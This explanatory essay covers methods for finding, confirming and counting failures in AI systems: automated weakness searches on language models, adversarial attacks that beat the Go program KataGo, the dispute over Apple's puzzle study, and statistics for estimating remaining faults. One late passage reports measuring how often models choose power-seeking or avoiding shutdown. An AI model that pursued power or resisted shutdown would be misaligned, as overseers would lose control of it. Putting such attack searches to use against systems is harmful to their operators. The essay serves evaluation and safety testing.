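Small random changes to a written question can make it nonsensical, but a language model can rewrite it sensibly. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) had one model look for weaknesses in another. They first recorded the target model's answers and reasoning on an existing test. The questioning model then read a selection of right and wrong answers, described a possible weakness, and wrote a new question to test for it. The program kept the question if the target got it wrong and it wasn't too similar to the others. Finally, the program grouped the kept questions and described each group in a sentence.

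The method produced hundreds of these descriptions, while a similar earlier method produced eight. Some descriptions are quite specific. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet linked progress in quantum computing too closely with progress towards human-level AI, and the small reasoning model o3-mini had particular trouble with legal questions that involved hypothetical cases. Getting about 50 successful questions takes roughly a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input, which costs far less than training a Go attacker.

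In forecasting, Brown and colleagues could look for mistakes without waiting for the events. They asked for the probability *a* that one event happens, the probability *b* that a second happens if the first does, and the probability *c* that both happen. A consistent forecaster must give *c* = *ab*. They measured the violation as

v = |*ab* − *c*| / √(*ab*(*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)) + *c*(1 − *c*))

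with a small constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero. If a model answers 50%, 40% and 40%, then *ab* is 20% and the violation is about 0.34. The search started from the ten worst cases in a set of 100 and continued until it had 30 questions with violations above 0.30.

GPT-4o's violations depended heavily on which model wrote the questions, averaging 0.33 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.62 with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. A tester comparing two systems should therefore use the same questioner for both. Letting the questioner read the target's reasoning led to harder legal questions, but generally didn't help with questions about common false beliefs.

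Brown and colleagues extended the search to 160 questions on a test of politeness in four languages, and the new questions stayed about as difficult and varied as the earlier ones. This is some evidence that the search wasn't running out of failures, but 160 questions is a small number. The target models are also long out of date. Current models would probably answer many of the old questions correctly, so a fair test would need a new search with a current questioner.

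Hundreds of descriptions don't amount to hundreds of failure classes either, because many of them describe the questions rather than the cause of the mistakes. The legal descriptions include "contains cross-references" and "features nested lists for clarity". A model might fail on a contract with nested lists because of the lists, because the contract is long, or because a legal term is obscure. To find out which, the tester would need versions of the same question that differ in only one of these features.

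### Choosing a search and interpreting the result

A tester's access to a system limits which of these methods they can use. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network as often as they liked because it is public, but an outside tester of a commercial system often sees only its answers. Such a tester can search for weaknesses in an open system and then try them on the closed one.

In Go, people have been better than programs at adapting an attack on one system to others. The ring attacker, trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Human players who understood the idea have since beaten both, as well as FineArt, whose code isn't public. So if a failure doesn't carry over to a second system, the tester should work out its cause and write a new task for that system before concluding that the system doesn't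 have the weakness.

An unsuccessful search shows only that one method with one budget found no reliable weakness, and a better method could still find one. Against the nine-round KataGo at 4,096 steps, the ninth attacker won 59% of games, while the separate attacker won 4%. A tester who saw only the second result might have called the program nearly safe. The versions from rounds five, six and eight also seemed fairly safe until the ninth attacker beat them all. Tseng and colleagues think the attackers trained in those rounds had got stuck.

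The variety of attacks a search finds depends on where it starts. When Tseng and colleagues continued training the existing ring attackers, they got more ring attacks. For KataGo's May 2024 version, this took only about 290 more GPU-days. They found the gift attack by starting from an early copy of the attacker that had not yet learned to make rings. Fixing a known weakness can also lead a search to a different kind of attack. Wang and colleagues found the ring attack only after they had blocked the passing trick.

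All this work on KataGo found three classes of failure, grouped by cause: passing, rings and gifts. Training the attackers took about 20, 2,200 and 1,900 GPU-days respectively. *Adversarial policies in Go* also lists a more complicated ring attack as a new strategy, and counting it separately would make four classes. Three or four classes are too few to show whether new ones are becoming harder to find, especially since the passing attack worked only when KataGo used little or no search.

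To compare an old system with a new one, a tester should run a fresh search on each. Repeating the old failures only shows whether the developers have fixed them. The ring attacker trained against KataGo's December 2023 version won 65% of games at 4,096 steps. It won only 3% against the May 2024 version, which had trained on positions from that attack, but a newly trained attacker won 75% against that same version.

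## Checking that the failure belongs to the system

A wrong answer in a test isn't always the system's fault. The puzzle may be impossible, the software may cut the answer short, or the model may get the same question right on the next nine tries. A careful tester checks seven things before reporting a failure:

1. The task has an answer.
2. The wording is clear.
3. The answer fits within the allowed length.
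4. The system has the tools and memory it would have in use.
5. People succeed under the same conditions.
6. The failure recurs over repeated runs.
7. The model is current.

Checking the task costs almost nothing, so it comes before the checks that need volunteers or many paid runs. A 2025 dispute over an Apple study involved nearly all of these checks.

### The Apple study

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disc can move at a time, and a larger disc can't go on top of a smaller one.

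| Puzzle | Goal | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* discs to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 discs (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Get *n* actors and their *n* agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for 3 pairs | About 3 pairs |
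| Blocks World | Restack *n* blocks in a given order | Grows roughly in line with *n* | By 30 blocks |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each produced 25 answers per puzzle size, and Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A program replayed every list of moves and counted a single illegal move as failure. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four puzzles as the puzzles got larger. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

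In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus presented the study as support for his argument, made since 1998, that neural networks break down outside their training distribution.

### Impossible puzzles and unclear instructions

Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for up to three pairs and a three-person boat for more. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that six or more pairs can't cross in a three-person boat, so a model would score zero on those puzzles however well it reasoned. A solver like the one for the farmer's puzzle would have caught the mistake, because twelve people and a boat have only 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements.

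Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's comment, and *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes Lawsen as saying that it was meant as satire. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed it as an error-ridden joke. It did contain errors, but its point about the boat still holds, because anyone can check whether a puzzle has a solution.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues kept only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable. This is a good reply, but not all reasoning models of the time had this weakness. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, ten times each. It had little trouble with a boat for two, and got 100 pairs across in a boat for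 four. That solution is long but repetitive, since two pairs can cross and one can come back, over and over. Gemini struggled with four pairs in a boat for three, and especially with five.

The instructions had problems too. The Blocks World prompt required the fewest possible moves, but the marking program accepted any valid solution. Lawsen noted that finding a good solution is easy but finding the shortest is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions may have attempted a harder problem than necessary. Another instruction required models to include the complete list of moves when exploring solutions in their reasoning. In an early version of the comment, Lawsen took this to mean that models had to write out the list at every step, but readers pointed out that the models didn't do this in practice. If people who have studied a prompt disagree about what it means, a tester should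 rewrite it and run the test again.

### Answers that are too long

Lawsen estimated that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens to write:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the moves alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

No model could write out the solution for 13 discs within the limit of 64,000 tokens, and the revised study leaves out puzzles with more than 12. But the models had already collapsed at around 8 discs. This is Marcus's main point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit.

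The models may have failed because they stopped before finishing. Lawsen quotes a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would also explain why the reasoning got shorter on the larger puzzles. A model that stops early has still failed to do what the user asked, but its failure is weak evidence of whether it could plan the moves.

Another explanation is that small slips add up. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so if the chance of a slip on each move stays the same, the chance of a perfect solution is roughly squared. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with 8 discs. Squaring that gives about 3% for 9 discs, or on average less than one success in 25 tries, and R1's success rate did collapse at 9. Claude's results fit this explanation less well. Marcus reports that it solved somewhat under 80% of the puzzles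 with 7 discs and almost none with 8. Even a success rate of 60% with 7 discs should leave about 36% with 8, so Claude probably made more slips per move on the larger puzzle, or stopped attempting full solutions.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the idea that these failures are slips. Models had to write the first part of a solution for 10 discs, which were numbered in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy collapsed as the part they had to write got longer, and the results fitted a curve for small random errors that accumulate.

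Shojaee and colleagues have two arguments against this explanation. They reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose its most likely next token, and it still collapsed. But this removes only the randomness in choosing tokens, and the most likely token can be wrong. They also gave the models methods for solving the puzzles, which didn't help. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is expected if the models already knew the method and made mistakes carrying it out. For Checker Jumping, the method was to try every legal move and back up from dead ends, so it didn't tell the models which move was right.

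Slips can't easily explain the failure on the river puzzle. Claude was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with 5 discs, which takes 31 moves. But it failed the three-pair river crossing, which takes 11, often by the fourth move. The Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for every move, whereas the river puzzle requires a search. The river puzzle failure is therefore better evidence of a planning failure than the more famous result with 8 discs. The three-pair version is a classic, so rarity may not be the cause, although Shojaee and colleagues suggest that such river puzzles are rare on the web.

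A tester can avoid the output limit by asking for a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting each request from the position the previous one had reached. The model still began to fail at around 8 discs. The output limit therefore can't fully explain the failures, but slips still might, because a single wrong move still ruined the solution.

### Tools and memory

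Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and they nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen admits to running too few trials for firm statistics, but the result isn't surprising, since the program is a standard exercise for students.

Shojaee and colleagues left out tools for that reason. The models have probably seen such programs in training, so writing one would show little about whether they can work through a problem. Marcus compares the restriction to a maths exam in which students have to integrate by hand, although software could do it. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar reason for banning code in its tests on a small sliding-tile puzzle.

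Testing without tools is reasonable if the tester wants to know what the model can do unaided. But someone using an AI system that can run code wants to know what the whole system can do, and the results can be very different. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 on problems that require long chains of reasoning. On the longest problems, Sol got 1 of 100 right without tools and Opus got none. With tools, accuracy was 88%. Changing a rule can show whether the model is only recalling a familiar program.

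The harness can also cause failures. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 got only 7 of 11 questions right when it used little reasoning. The researchers later found that no saved script reproduced the result, and a new run with the reasoning setting checked gave 11 out of 11. They withdrew the claim and blamed the harness. Chance could also explain the difference, because four failures spread at random over the 22 answers from the two runs would all land in the same run about 9% of the time. Scores on unseen games have also changed with how the harness stores what the model has learned.

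### People under the same conditions

The Apple study has no human baseline. Marcus says that a bright, patient seven-year-old can solve the Tower of Hanoi with practice, though he concedes that many people make mistakes with 8 discs. A child with real discs can see the position and take back a bad move, whereas the models had to write out a complete solution in a fixed format and failed if they made one mistake. A fair comparison would give people the same written instructions, no discs and only one attempt.

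He answers that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably, so human errors don't excuse a machine's. He adds that a model that succeeds with 6 discs and fails with 8 is dangerous because its success with 6 makes users think it has a general solution. If people can't predict where a model will fail, they have to test it on everything.

The best reply is that Marcus has changed the question. A person who can't write out 255 moves without a mistake may still understand the puzzle, and a sensible person would write a program instead. The models could also explain the method and write that program. Their failure shows that they were unreliable at carrying out hundreds of steps themselves, which is a much narrower claim than saying they couldn't reason.

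Both arguments have merit, but they support different claims. Marcus is right that a user shouldn't trust such a model with a long calculation unless something checks the result. The further claim that the models lacked general reasoning needs evidence from tasks that people can do under the same conditions, and the Tower of Hanoi with 8 discs is a poor example of such a task.

In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline for each game is that at least two people without special training have solved it. This shows that people can solve the games, but not how often a typical person does.

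### Repeated runs

Shojaee and colleagues ran each puzzle 25 times, which gives far stronger evidence than a single screenshot. A model with a real success rate of 10% would fail all 25 tries only about 7% of the time. With ten tries, as in the retest by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, it would fail all ten about 35% of the time.

Two readers of Marcus's essay reported successes but did not say how many times they had tried. One got a correct solution for 8 discs from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other got one for 9 discs, though only at quiet times of day.

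### Old models and current claims

The models in the Apple study are well over a year old. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models on nine kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. GPT-5 Pro could solve most of them up to the fifth or sixth level of difficulty, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke down between the first and third levels on the harder kinds. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeeded at block-stacking tasks. So within a year the collapse had moved to larger puzzles but hadn't disappeared. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro are no longer current either, so we can't tell from the 2025 results where today's models break down.

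Marcus points out that a bigger model may do better only because it was trained on the particular problem. After a study this famous, a tester should use new variants as well as the original puzzles.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warned that researchers often cite the failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. One example is a 2017 study that added misleading text to reading-comprehension questions. The best system it tested scored 39 out of 100 on the harder version. By 2019 a newer model scored 69, with about half the error, but researchers kept citing the 2017 study as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

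Bowman also looked at ten papers analysing language models, all from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, which came out in 2018. The model's age can make a large difference to the results. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while DeBERTa, a later model that researchers could test in much the same way, scored 96%. Some delay is unavoidable because careful analysis takes time, but researchers can at least state the model's age and rerun the test on a newer model.

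### What selection does to the evidence

People share absurd answers from AI systems but rarely ordinary correct ones. Researchers may do something similar if they publish the puzzles a model failed and leave out those it solved. Even if every published failure is real, readers can be badly misled about how common failures are.

Selection also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each fail 10% of questions, and their failures are unrelated. A tester keeps only the questions that A got wrong. If A's answers don't change, it scores 0% on the new set, while B scores about 90%. B looks far better, although the two were equally accurate on the original questions.

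Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each model in turn to filter out the easy questions from four standard tests, then tested all the models on the remaining questions. Nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when it had done the filtering itself, and none rose.

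The strongest filters generally made the rankings less reliable. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. The scores were then so close together that a few answers could change the order.

The filtered sets also had more questions on which human annotators disagreed. Some of these questions may have been difficult, and others ambiguous or wrongly marked. Bowman points out that choosing only questions where a careful person disagrees with the majority would produce a test on which that person scores 0%. An absolute score on a selected set is therefore a poor measure of ability.

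Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a question set's difficulty with the model used to select the questions. A tester who wants to compare two models should run both on all the questions, including those that neither model failed.

### Reporting a failure

Suppose a tester writes 400 variants of a river puzzle, runs each one once and posts only the three wrong answers. Readers can't tell whether the model failed 3 of 3 variants or 3 of 400, which is a failure rate of 0.75%.

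Even that number could come from two very different models. One might fail the same three variants every time and no others. Another might have a 0.75% chance of failing each variant, so it would also fail three on average, but different ones each time. If the tester reran the three failed variants, the second model would get them all right about 98% of the time.

The tester therefore runs each failed variant 20 more times and gives it to 40 people under the same conditions. The results might look like this:

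| Failed variant | Model wrong in 20 new runs | People correct out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A larger boat | 19 | 38 |
| A different pair of animals in conflict | 6 | 15 |
| An extra sack of salt | 0 | 39 |

The variant with the larger boat is the only one that the model reliably fails and people find easy. The variant with the different animals may be hard or badly worded, since most people got it wrong too. The answer about the salt was probably a rare slip. The model may also occasionally fail some of the 397 variants it got right, because it tried each only once. Rerunning a random sample of them would help to find out.

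A useful report would read something like this: "We wrote 400 variants and ran each once. The model failed three, so we ran each of those 20 more times. It failed 19 runs of the first, 6 of the second and none of the third. We also gave 40 people the same text and one attempt at each variant. 38 answered the first correctly, 15 the second and 39 the third." The report should also include the exact model version, date, reasoning setting, tools and output limit, and how the tester chose the variants. Bowman would add whether the model is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model.

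## Estimating how many failures remain

A tester who has confirmed three failures will probably want to know how many remain. Software engineers have worked on this question for decades, because a program that passes all its tests can still contain faults. Their mathematics also works for AI systems, as long as the company doesn't replace the system during testing.

### How fast the yield falls

Suppose a tester draws every test at random from the same source, and failure class *i* turns up in any one test with probability *pᵢ*. Whenever a class turns up, the developers repair it at once and change nothing else. The chance that class *i* is still there after *t* tests is (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵗ, which is very close to e^(−*pᵢt*) when *pᵢ* is small. The next test reveals the class only if it is still there and happens to turn up, which has a probability of about *pᵢ*e^(−*pᵢt*). Adding this up over all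 the classes gives the expected number of new classes per test:

yield after *t* tests ≈ Σ *pᵢ* e^(−*pᵢt*)

Each term shrinks as *t* grows, so the expected yield falls. This would happen even without the repairs, because a tester who ignored repeats would find new classes at the same rate. The repairs make the system's failure rate fall too, when it would otherwise stay at its starting level.

A system might have 10 failure classes that each appear in one test out of 100, 100 classes that each appear in one out of 1,000, and 1,000 classes that each appear in one out of 10,000. Each group initially adds 0.10 to the yield, so the total starts at 0.30.

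| Tests so far | Yield per test | Classes found | Rarest classes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 26 | 990 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 168 | 905 |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 742 | 368 |
| 100,000 | under 0.00001 | 1,110 | practically none |

At first the tester needs about three tests to find a new class of failure. After 10,000 tests, it takes about 27. The failure rate has fallen from 30% to under 4%, yet a third of the original classes remain.

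### A limit on the yield

In practice nobody knows the values of *pᵢ*. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a limit that doesn't depend on them. After a lot of testing, a common class has almost certainly turned up already and a very rare one is unlikely to turn up next, so the classes that contribute most to the yield are those of intermediate frequency.

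To find out where, take the derivative of *p*e^(−*pt*) with respect to *p*, which is (1 − *pt*)e^(−*pt*). It is zero when *p* = 1/*t*, and the contribution at that point is 1/(e*t*), where e is about 2.718. No class can contribute more than this, however common or rare it is. If there are *N* classes, then

yield after *t* tests ≤ *N*/(e*t*)

For the system above, with 1,110 classes, the limit after 1,000 tests is 0.41, which is no help because the yield started at only 0.30. After 10,000 tests the limit is 0.041, only slightly above the true yield of 0.037, because nearly all the remaining classes have the worst possible value of *p* for that number of tests. After 100,000 tests the limit is about 900 times the true yield.

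The drawback is that the tester has to know *N*. Software engineers can estimate the number of faults in a program from its size, but there is no accepted way to do this for a language model. Bishop and Bloomfield also consider an extreme case with infinitely many, infinitely small faults, where testing and repair would not change the failure rate. If Marcus is right that failures are inherent in how neural networks learn, a language model might be closer to this case than an ordinary program is.

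The limit also depends on the assumptions about testing and repair, though Bishop and Bloomfield show that violating some of them has little effect in the long run. If a repair introduces a new fault, testing time is counted from zero for that fault only. If developers need to see each fault *d* times before they can repair it, the limit is *d* times as high.

A change in how people use the system matters more in the short run. When people start using it in a new area, no one has tested for the faults there, and the failure rate jumps. A tester who switched to chess positions after months of river puzzles would see the same jump. The rule that the yield can only fall applies only within a single source of tests.

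Bishop and Bloomfield checked the limit against old records. In an experiment with 31 known faults and random test data, the program nearly always ran at least as long between failures as the limit implied. The one result far outside the limit came from a faulty repair. For a telephone exchange, they assumed the total number of faults was 50% higher than the number known. The equipment sometimes ran more than ten times longer between failures than the guaranteed minimum, and did worst when engineers installed it at new sites. These results are encouraging, but they aren't forecasts, because the fault counts came from the same records.

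### Why a long tail makes the fall slow

Adding 10,000 even rarer classes to the example, each with a probability of one in 100,000, raises the starting yield by only 0.10. But after 10,000 tests the yield is 0.13 instead of 0.037, and the tester needs 100,000 tests to bring it down to 0.037. Each further group of this kind would multiply the testing needed by ten.

The tail in this example is especially heavy, because each step down in probability brings ten times as many classes. Bishop and Bloomfield also looked at a milder tail, with as many classes with probabilities between one in 100 and one in 1,000 as between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and so on. The yield is then close to *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant and each tenfold range of probability contains about 2.3*k* classes. If *k* is 10, the tester finds about 23 new classes between the 100th test and the 1,000th, and another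 23 between the 1,000th and the 10,000th. The yield falls tenfold whenever the number of tests grows tenfold, but the tester keeps finding new classes until the tail ends.

A tester who has been finding failures steadily for years might therefore have few left to find or many. To find out, the tester has to look at which failures keep recurring.

### The chance that the next test shows something new

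During the Second World War, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good had to estimate the probability of events they had never seen. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, they developed their method while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. Software testers now use it for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. Barakat, in *Towards the absence of bugs*, quotes the version that Good published in 1953. For failure classes it becomes

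chance that the next test shows a new class ≈ *n₁*/*t*

where *n₁* is the number of classes seen exactly once in *t* tests.

This follows from the yield formula. The probability that class *i* turns up exactly once in *t* tests is about *pᵢt*e^(−*pᵢt*). Adding this up over all classes gives the expected value of *n₁*, which is about *t* times the yield, so *n₁*/*t* estimates the yield. If a test rarely shows two classes at once, the yield is practically the same as the chance of finding a new class. In the three-group example, about 127 classes will have turned up exactly once after 1,000 tests, which gives the correct estimate of 0.127. The tester doesn't need to know *N* or any of the probabilities.

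In a more realistic case, a model gets 60 out of 2,000 random puzzle variants wrong. The tester sorts the wrong answers into 14 classes, five of which contain only one answer. The chance that the next variant reveals a new class is about 5/2,000, or 0.25%, so the tester should expect to need about 400 more variants to find one. The overall failure rate is 3%, so most further failures will fall into classes already found. Because the estimate is based on only five single-answer classes, the true chance could easily be half or double that.

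The formula only works if classes can repeat. If the developers repair every class as soon as it turns up, each one appears exactly once, and *n₁* becomes uninformative. Shape of Code's *Moving to the 12th cycle in fault prediction modeling* (2018) criticises research papers that fit complicated equations to lists of when each fault first appeared. A basic model also needs the number of faults that have occurred twice, which such a list doesn't include. A tester should therefore finish a round of tests before anyone repairs the system.

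The result also depends on how the tester groups failures. A tester who sorted the same 60 wrong answers into 60 classes would get an estimate of 3% and conclude that every failure was new. A tester comparing two systems needs to group both sets of failures by the same rule, preferably without knowing which system produced which answer.

If testing finds no failures, *n₁* is zero and the formula gives zero, which is too optimistic. Software testers avoid this by counting the parts of a program that run for the first time. An input that triggers an undiscovered bug will normally also run new code, so the chance of running new code is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug. But several new lines of code often run together, and *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) reports that the usual estimate is then considerably too high. Language models have no obvious equivalent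 of a line of code that has never run.

### Estimating the number left

The chance that the next test reveals a new class of failure doesn't determine how many classes remain. A 1% chance could come from 100 undiscovered classes that each appear in one test in 10,000, or from 10,000 classes that each appear in one test in a million.

Ecologists have the same problem when they count the species in a forest. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) adapts their methods to software testing, including ways to estimate the total number of species and the effort needed to find 10% more. A well-known formula by the statistician Anne Chao uses *n₂*, the number of classes seen exactly twice:

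classes not yet seen ≥ about *n₁*²/(2*n₂*)

After 1,000 tests in the three-group example, about 127 classes have turned up once and 23 twice. The formula gives a minimum of about 350 unseen classes, but the true number is 942. After 10,000 tests, about 368 have turned up once and 184 twice. The formula now gives a minimum of 368, which is also the true number because the remaining classes are all equally rare.

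The first estimate is too low because most of the rarest classes have not appeared in the 1,000 tests, which therefore provide very little information about them. No formula can correct this without assuming something about how the frequencies of the rare classes are distributed. A tester can reasonably report 350 as a lower bound on the number of classes that remain.

### When the tester adapts

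All these estimates assume that the tests come from one source and that earlier results don't influence which test comes next. But a search for weaknesses deliberately uses earlier results to choose the next test. In the earlier example with three unusual features, the chance of a failure rises from 1 in 8,000 for a random task to 1 in 20 once a search has found two of the features. An estimate of that later chance based on the early tries would be 400 times too low.

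*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studied this problem in fuzzers that learn from their results. When an input reaches new code, such a fuzzer keeps it and makes altered copies, so its chance of hitting a particular bug rises as it works. Standard estimates made the programs look much safer than they were, so an engineer who relied on them might have to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. The researchers developed estimators that account for this rising chance, but designed them for fuzzing programs, not for questioning language models.

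Adapting can also push the estimate towards zero. If a tester finds one failing boat puzzle and writes 500 more like it, they may all fail for the same reason. That class of failure has then turned up many times, so *n₁* is zero and the formula gives no chance of finding a new class. Likewise, if Tseng and colleagues had counted only their ring attacks on KataGo, the formula would have given no chance of finding another kind, such as the gift attack.

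If a search avoids repeats, as Brown and colleagues' program does, nearly every kind of failure in its collection may appear only once. The formula would then greatly overestimate the chance of finding a new kind.

The simplest solution is to keep two separate sets of results, one from a search for new failures and one from random tests used to estimate how many remain. Only the random test results go into the formulas, so the estimate covers only failures that those tests could reveal.

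### Evidence from software

Ordinary programs do seem to have long tails of rare faults. Edward Adams of IBM reported in 1984 that many of the faults in large software products were so rare that a typical customer would almost never see them. Nobody could measure such rarity on a single machine, but a fault that occurs on one machine once in 1,000 years will occur about ten times a year across 10,000 machines. IBM charged customers by usage, so Adams could compare the faults with how much people had used the software. His data set is tiny but still one of the few public ones with usage figures, according to *What do we know about software reliability?*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list.

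Researchers have found it harder to settle whether old code eventually runs out of faults. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla examined records for four operating systems and, for three of them, found no convincing evidence that the rate of discovery had fallen. If the rate did not fall, finding and repairing holes had done little to reduce the number that remained.

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, measured how often people reported old security holes in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They searched its source code to find when each hole had first appeared. Of the 140 holes reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these old holes fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the rate fell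 from about one report every 20 days at the beginning to one every 42 days at the end.

The same model's estimate was that people had found about 68% of the original holes, which would leave about 42. This estimate is quite uncertain, because Ozment and Schechter tried seven models and only one fitted the data acceptably. They also had no record of how much time people spent looking. Reports may have fallen partly because people were losing interest, so the fall doesn't directly measure yield.

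Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both became less vulnerable, but today's developers didn't necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones. Old faults can therefore become rarer while new code introduces others.

The best evidence on how much testing new discoveries take comes from fuzzing, because a computer can record every test. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time. They assumed that a fuzzer on twice as many machines produces inputs twice as fast, and used their recordings to calculate the results for larger numbers of machines.

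Adding machines greatly reduced the time needed to find the same bugs. On a set of programs with known security holes, 512 machines would find in under a minute what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But finding more bugs in the same time required multiplying the number of machines for each additional bug. If every new bug needs twice as many machines as the last, finding ten more bugs takes 1,024 times as many machines.

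Böhme and Falk explain this with a tail like the milder one above, in which each doubling of the testing finds about the same number of new bugs. In a simulation with 1,000 such bugs, each doubling of the number of machines added nearly the same number of discoveries. The pattern wouldn't hold if only one bug remained or if all the bugs were equally easy to find. It also doesn't hold in the three-group example, where the tester finds 142 classes between the 100th test and the 1,000th and 574 between the 1,000th and the 10,000th, because the tail is heavier.

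When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners for comments, the security researcher Cornelius Aschermann gave a good reason not to read too much into the effort needed to find a bug. He replied that a bug's difficulty isn't fixed, and that better tools can reduce that effort by orders of magnitude. In the yield formula, a better tool raises some values of *pᵢ*, so a falling yield on a language model may mean that the tester has found most of what the current method can find, while many other failures remain.

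### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

A company may want to know whether a model that has never given dangerous instructions will ever do so. Counting past failures doesn't help, because there haven't been any. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a language model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that leads to a bad answer once in 10,000 tries looks safe in a single test, but it is less safe than one that leads to a bad answer once in a billion.

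Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of requests, such as 1,000, from a fixed source.
2. For each request, estimate the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Convert the ten highest probabilities into scores of −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the highest score expected among many more requests.

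The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of records such as the highest flood in a century. Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the line gives a probability of 10⁻⁴ for the worst request in 100 and 10⁻³ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has gone from −4 to −3, a factor of ¾. It should then be −2.25 for the worst request in 10,000, a probability of about 0.6%, and about −1.7 for the worst in 100,000, or about 2%.

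Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In one comparison, which used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and in another test 72% were. The average error across all settings, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts missed badly.

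The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. This difference matters for safety because a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is.

They also forecast how often a model given different instructions about its role would choose to gain power or avoid being switched off in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where nothing in the small sample had made the unwanted choice more likely than not. Multiple-choice answers may also differ from what a model would do in a real task.

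The models in these tests, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are out of date, but the method doesn't depend on a particular model. A tester could try 1,000 variants of a puzzle and use the results to forecast the failure probability of the worst variant among 100,000. The main difficulty is measuring small probabilities. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one specific answer directly, which takes a single pass through the model. An outside tester who sees only the answers would have to ask each question many times, because a probability of 0.01% produces one failure in 10,000 tries on average. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by stopping early on requests whose probabilities are unlikely to be among the ten highest.

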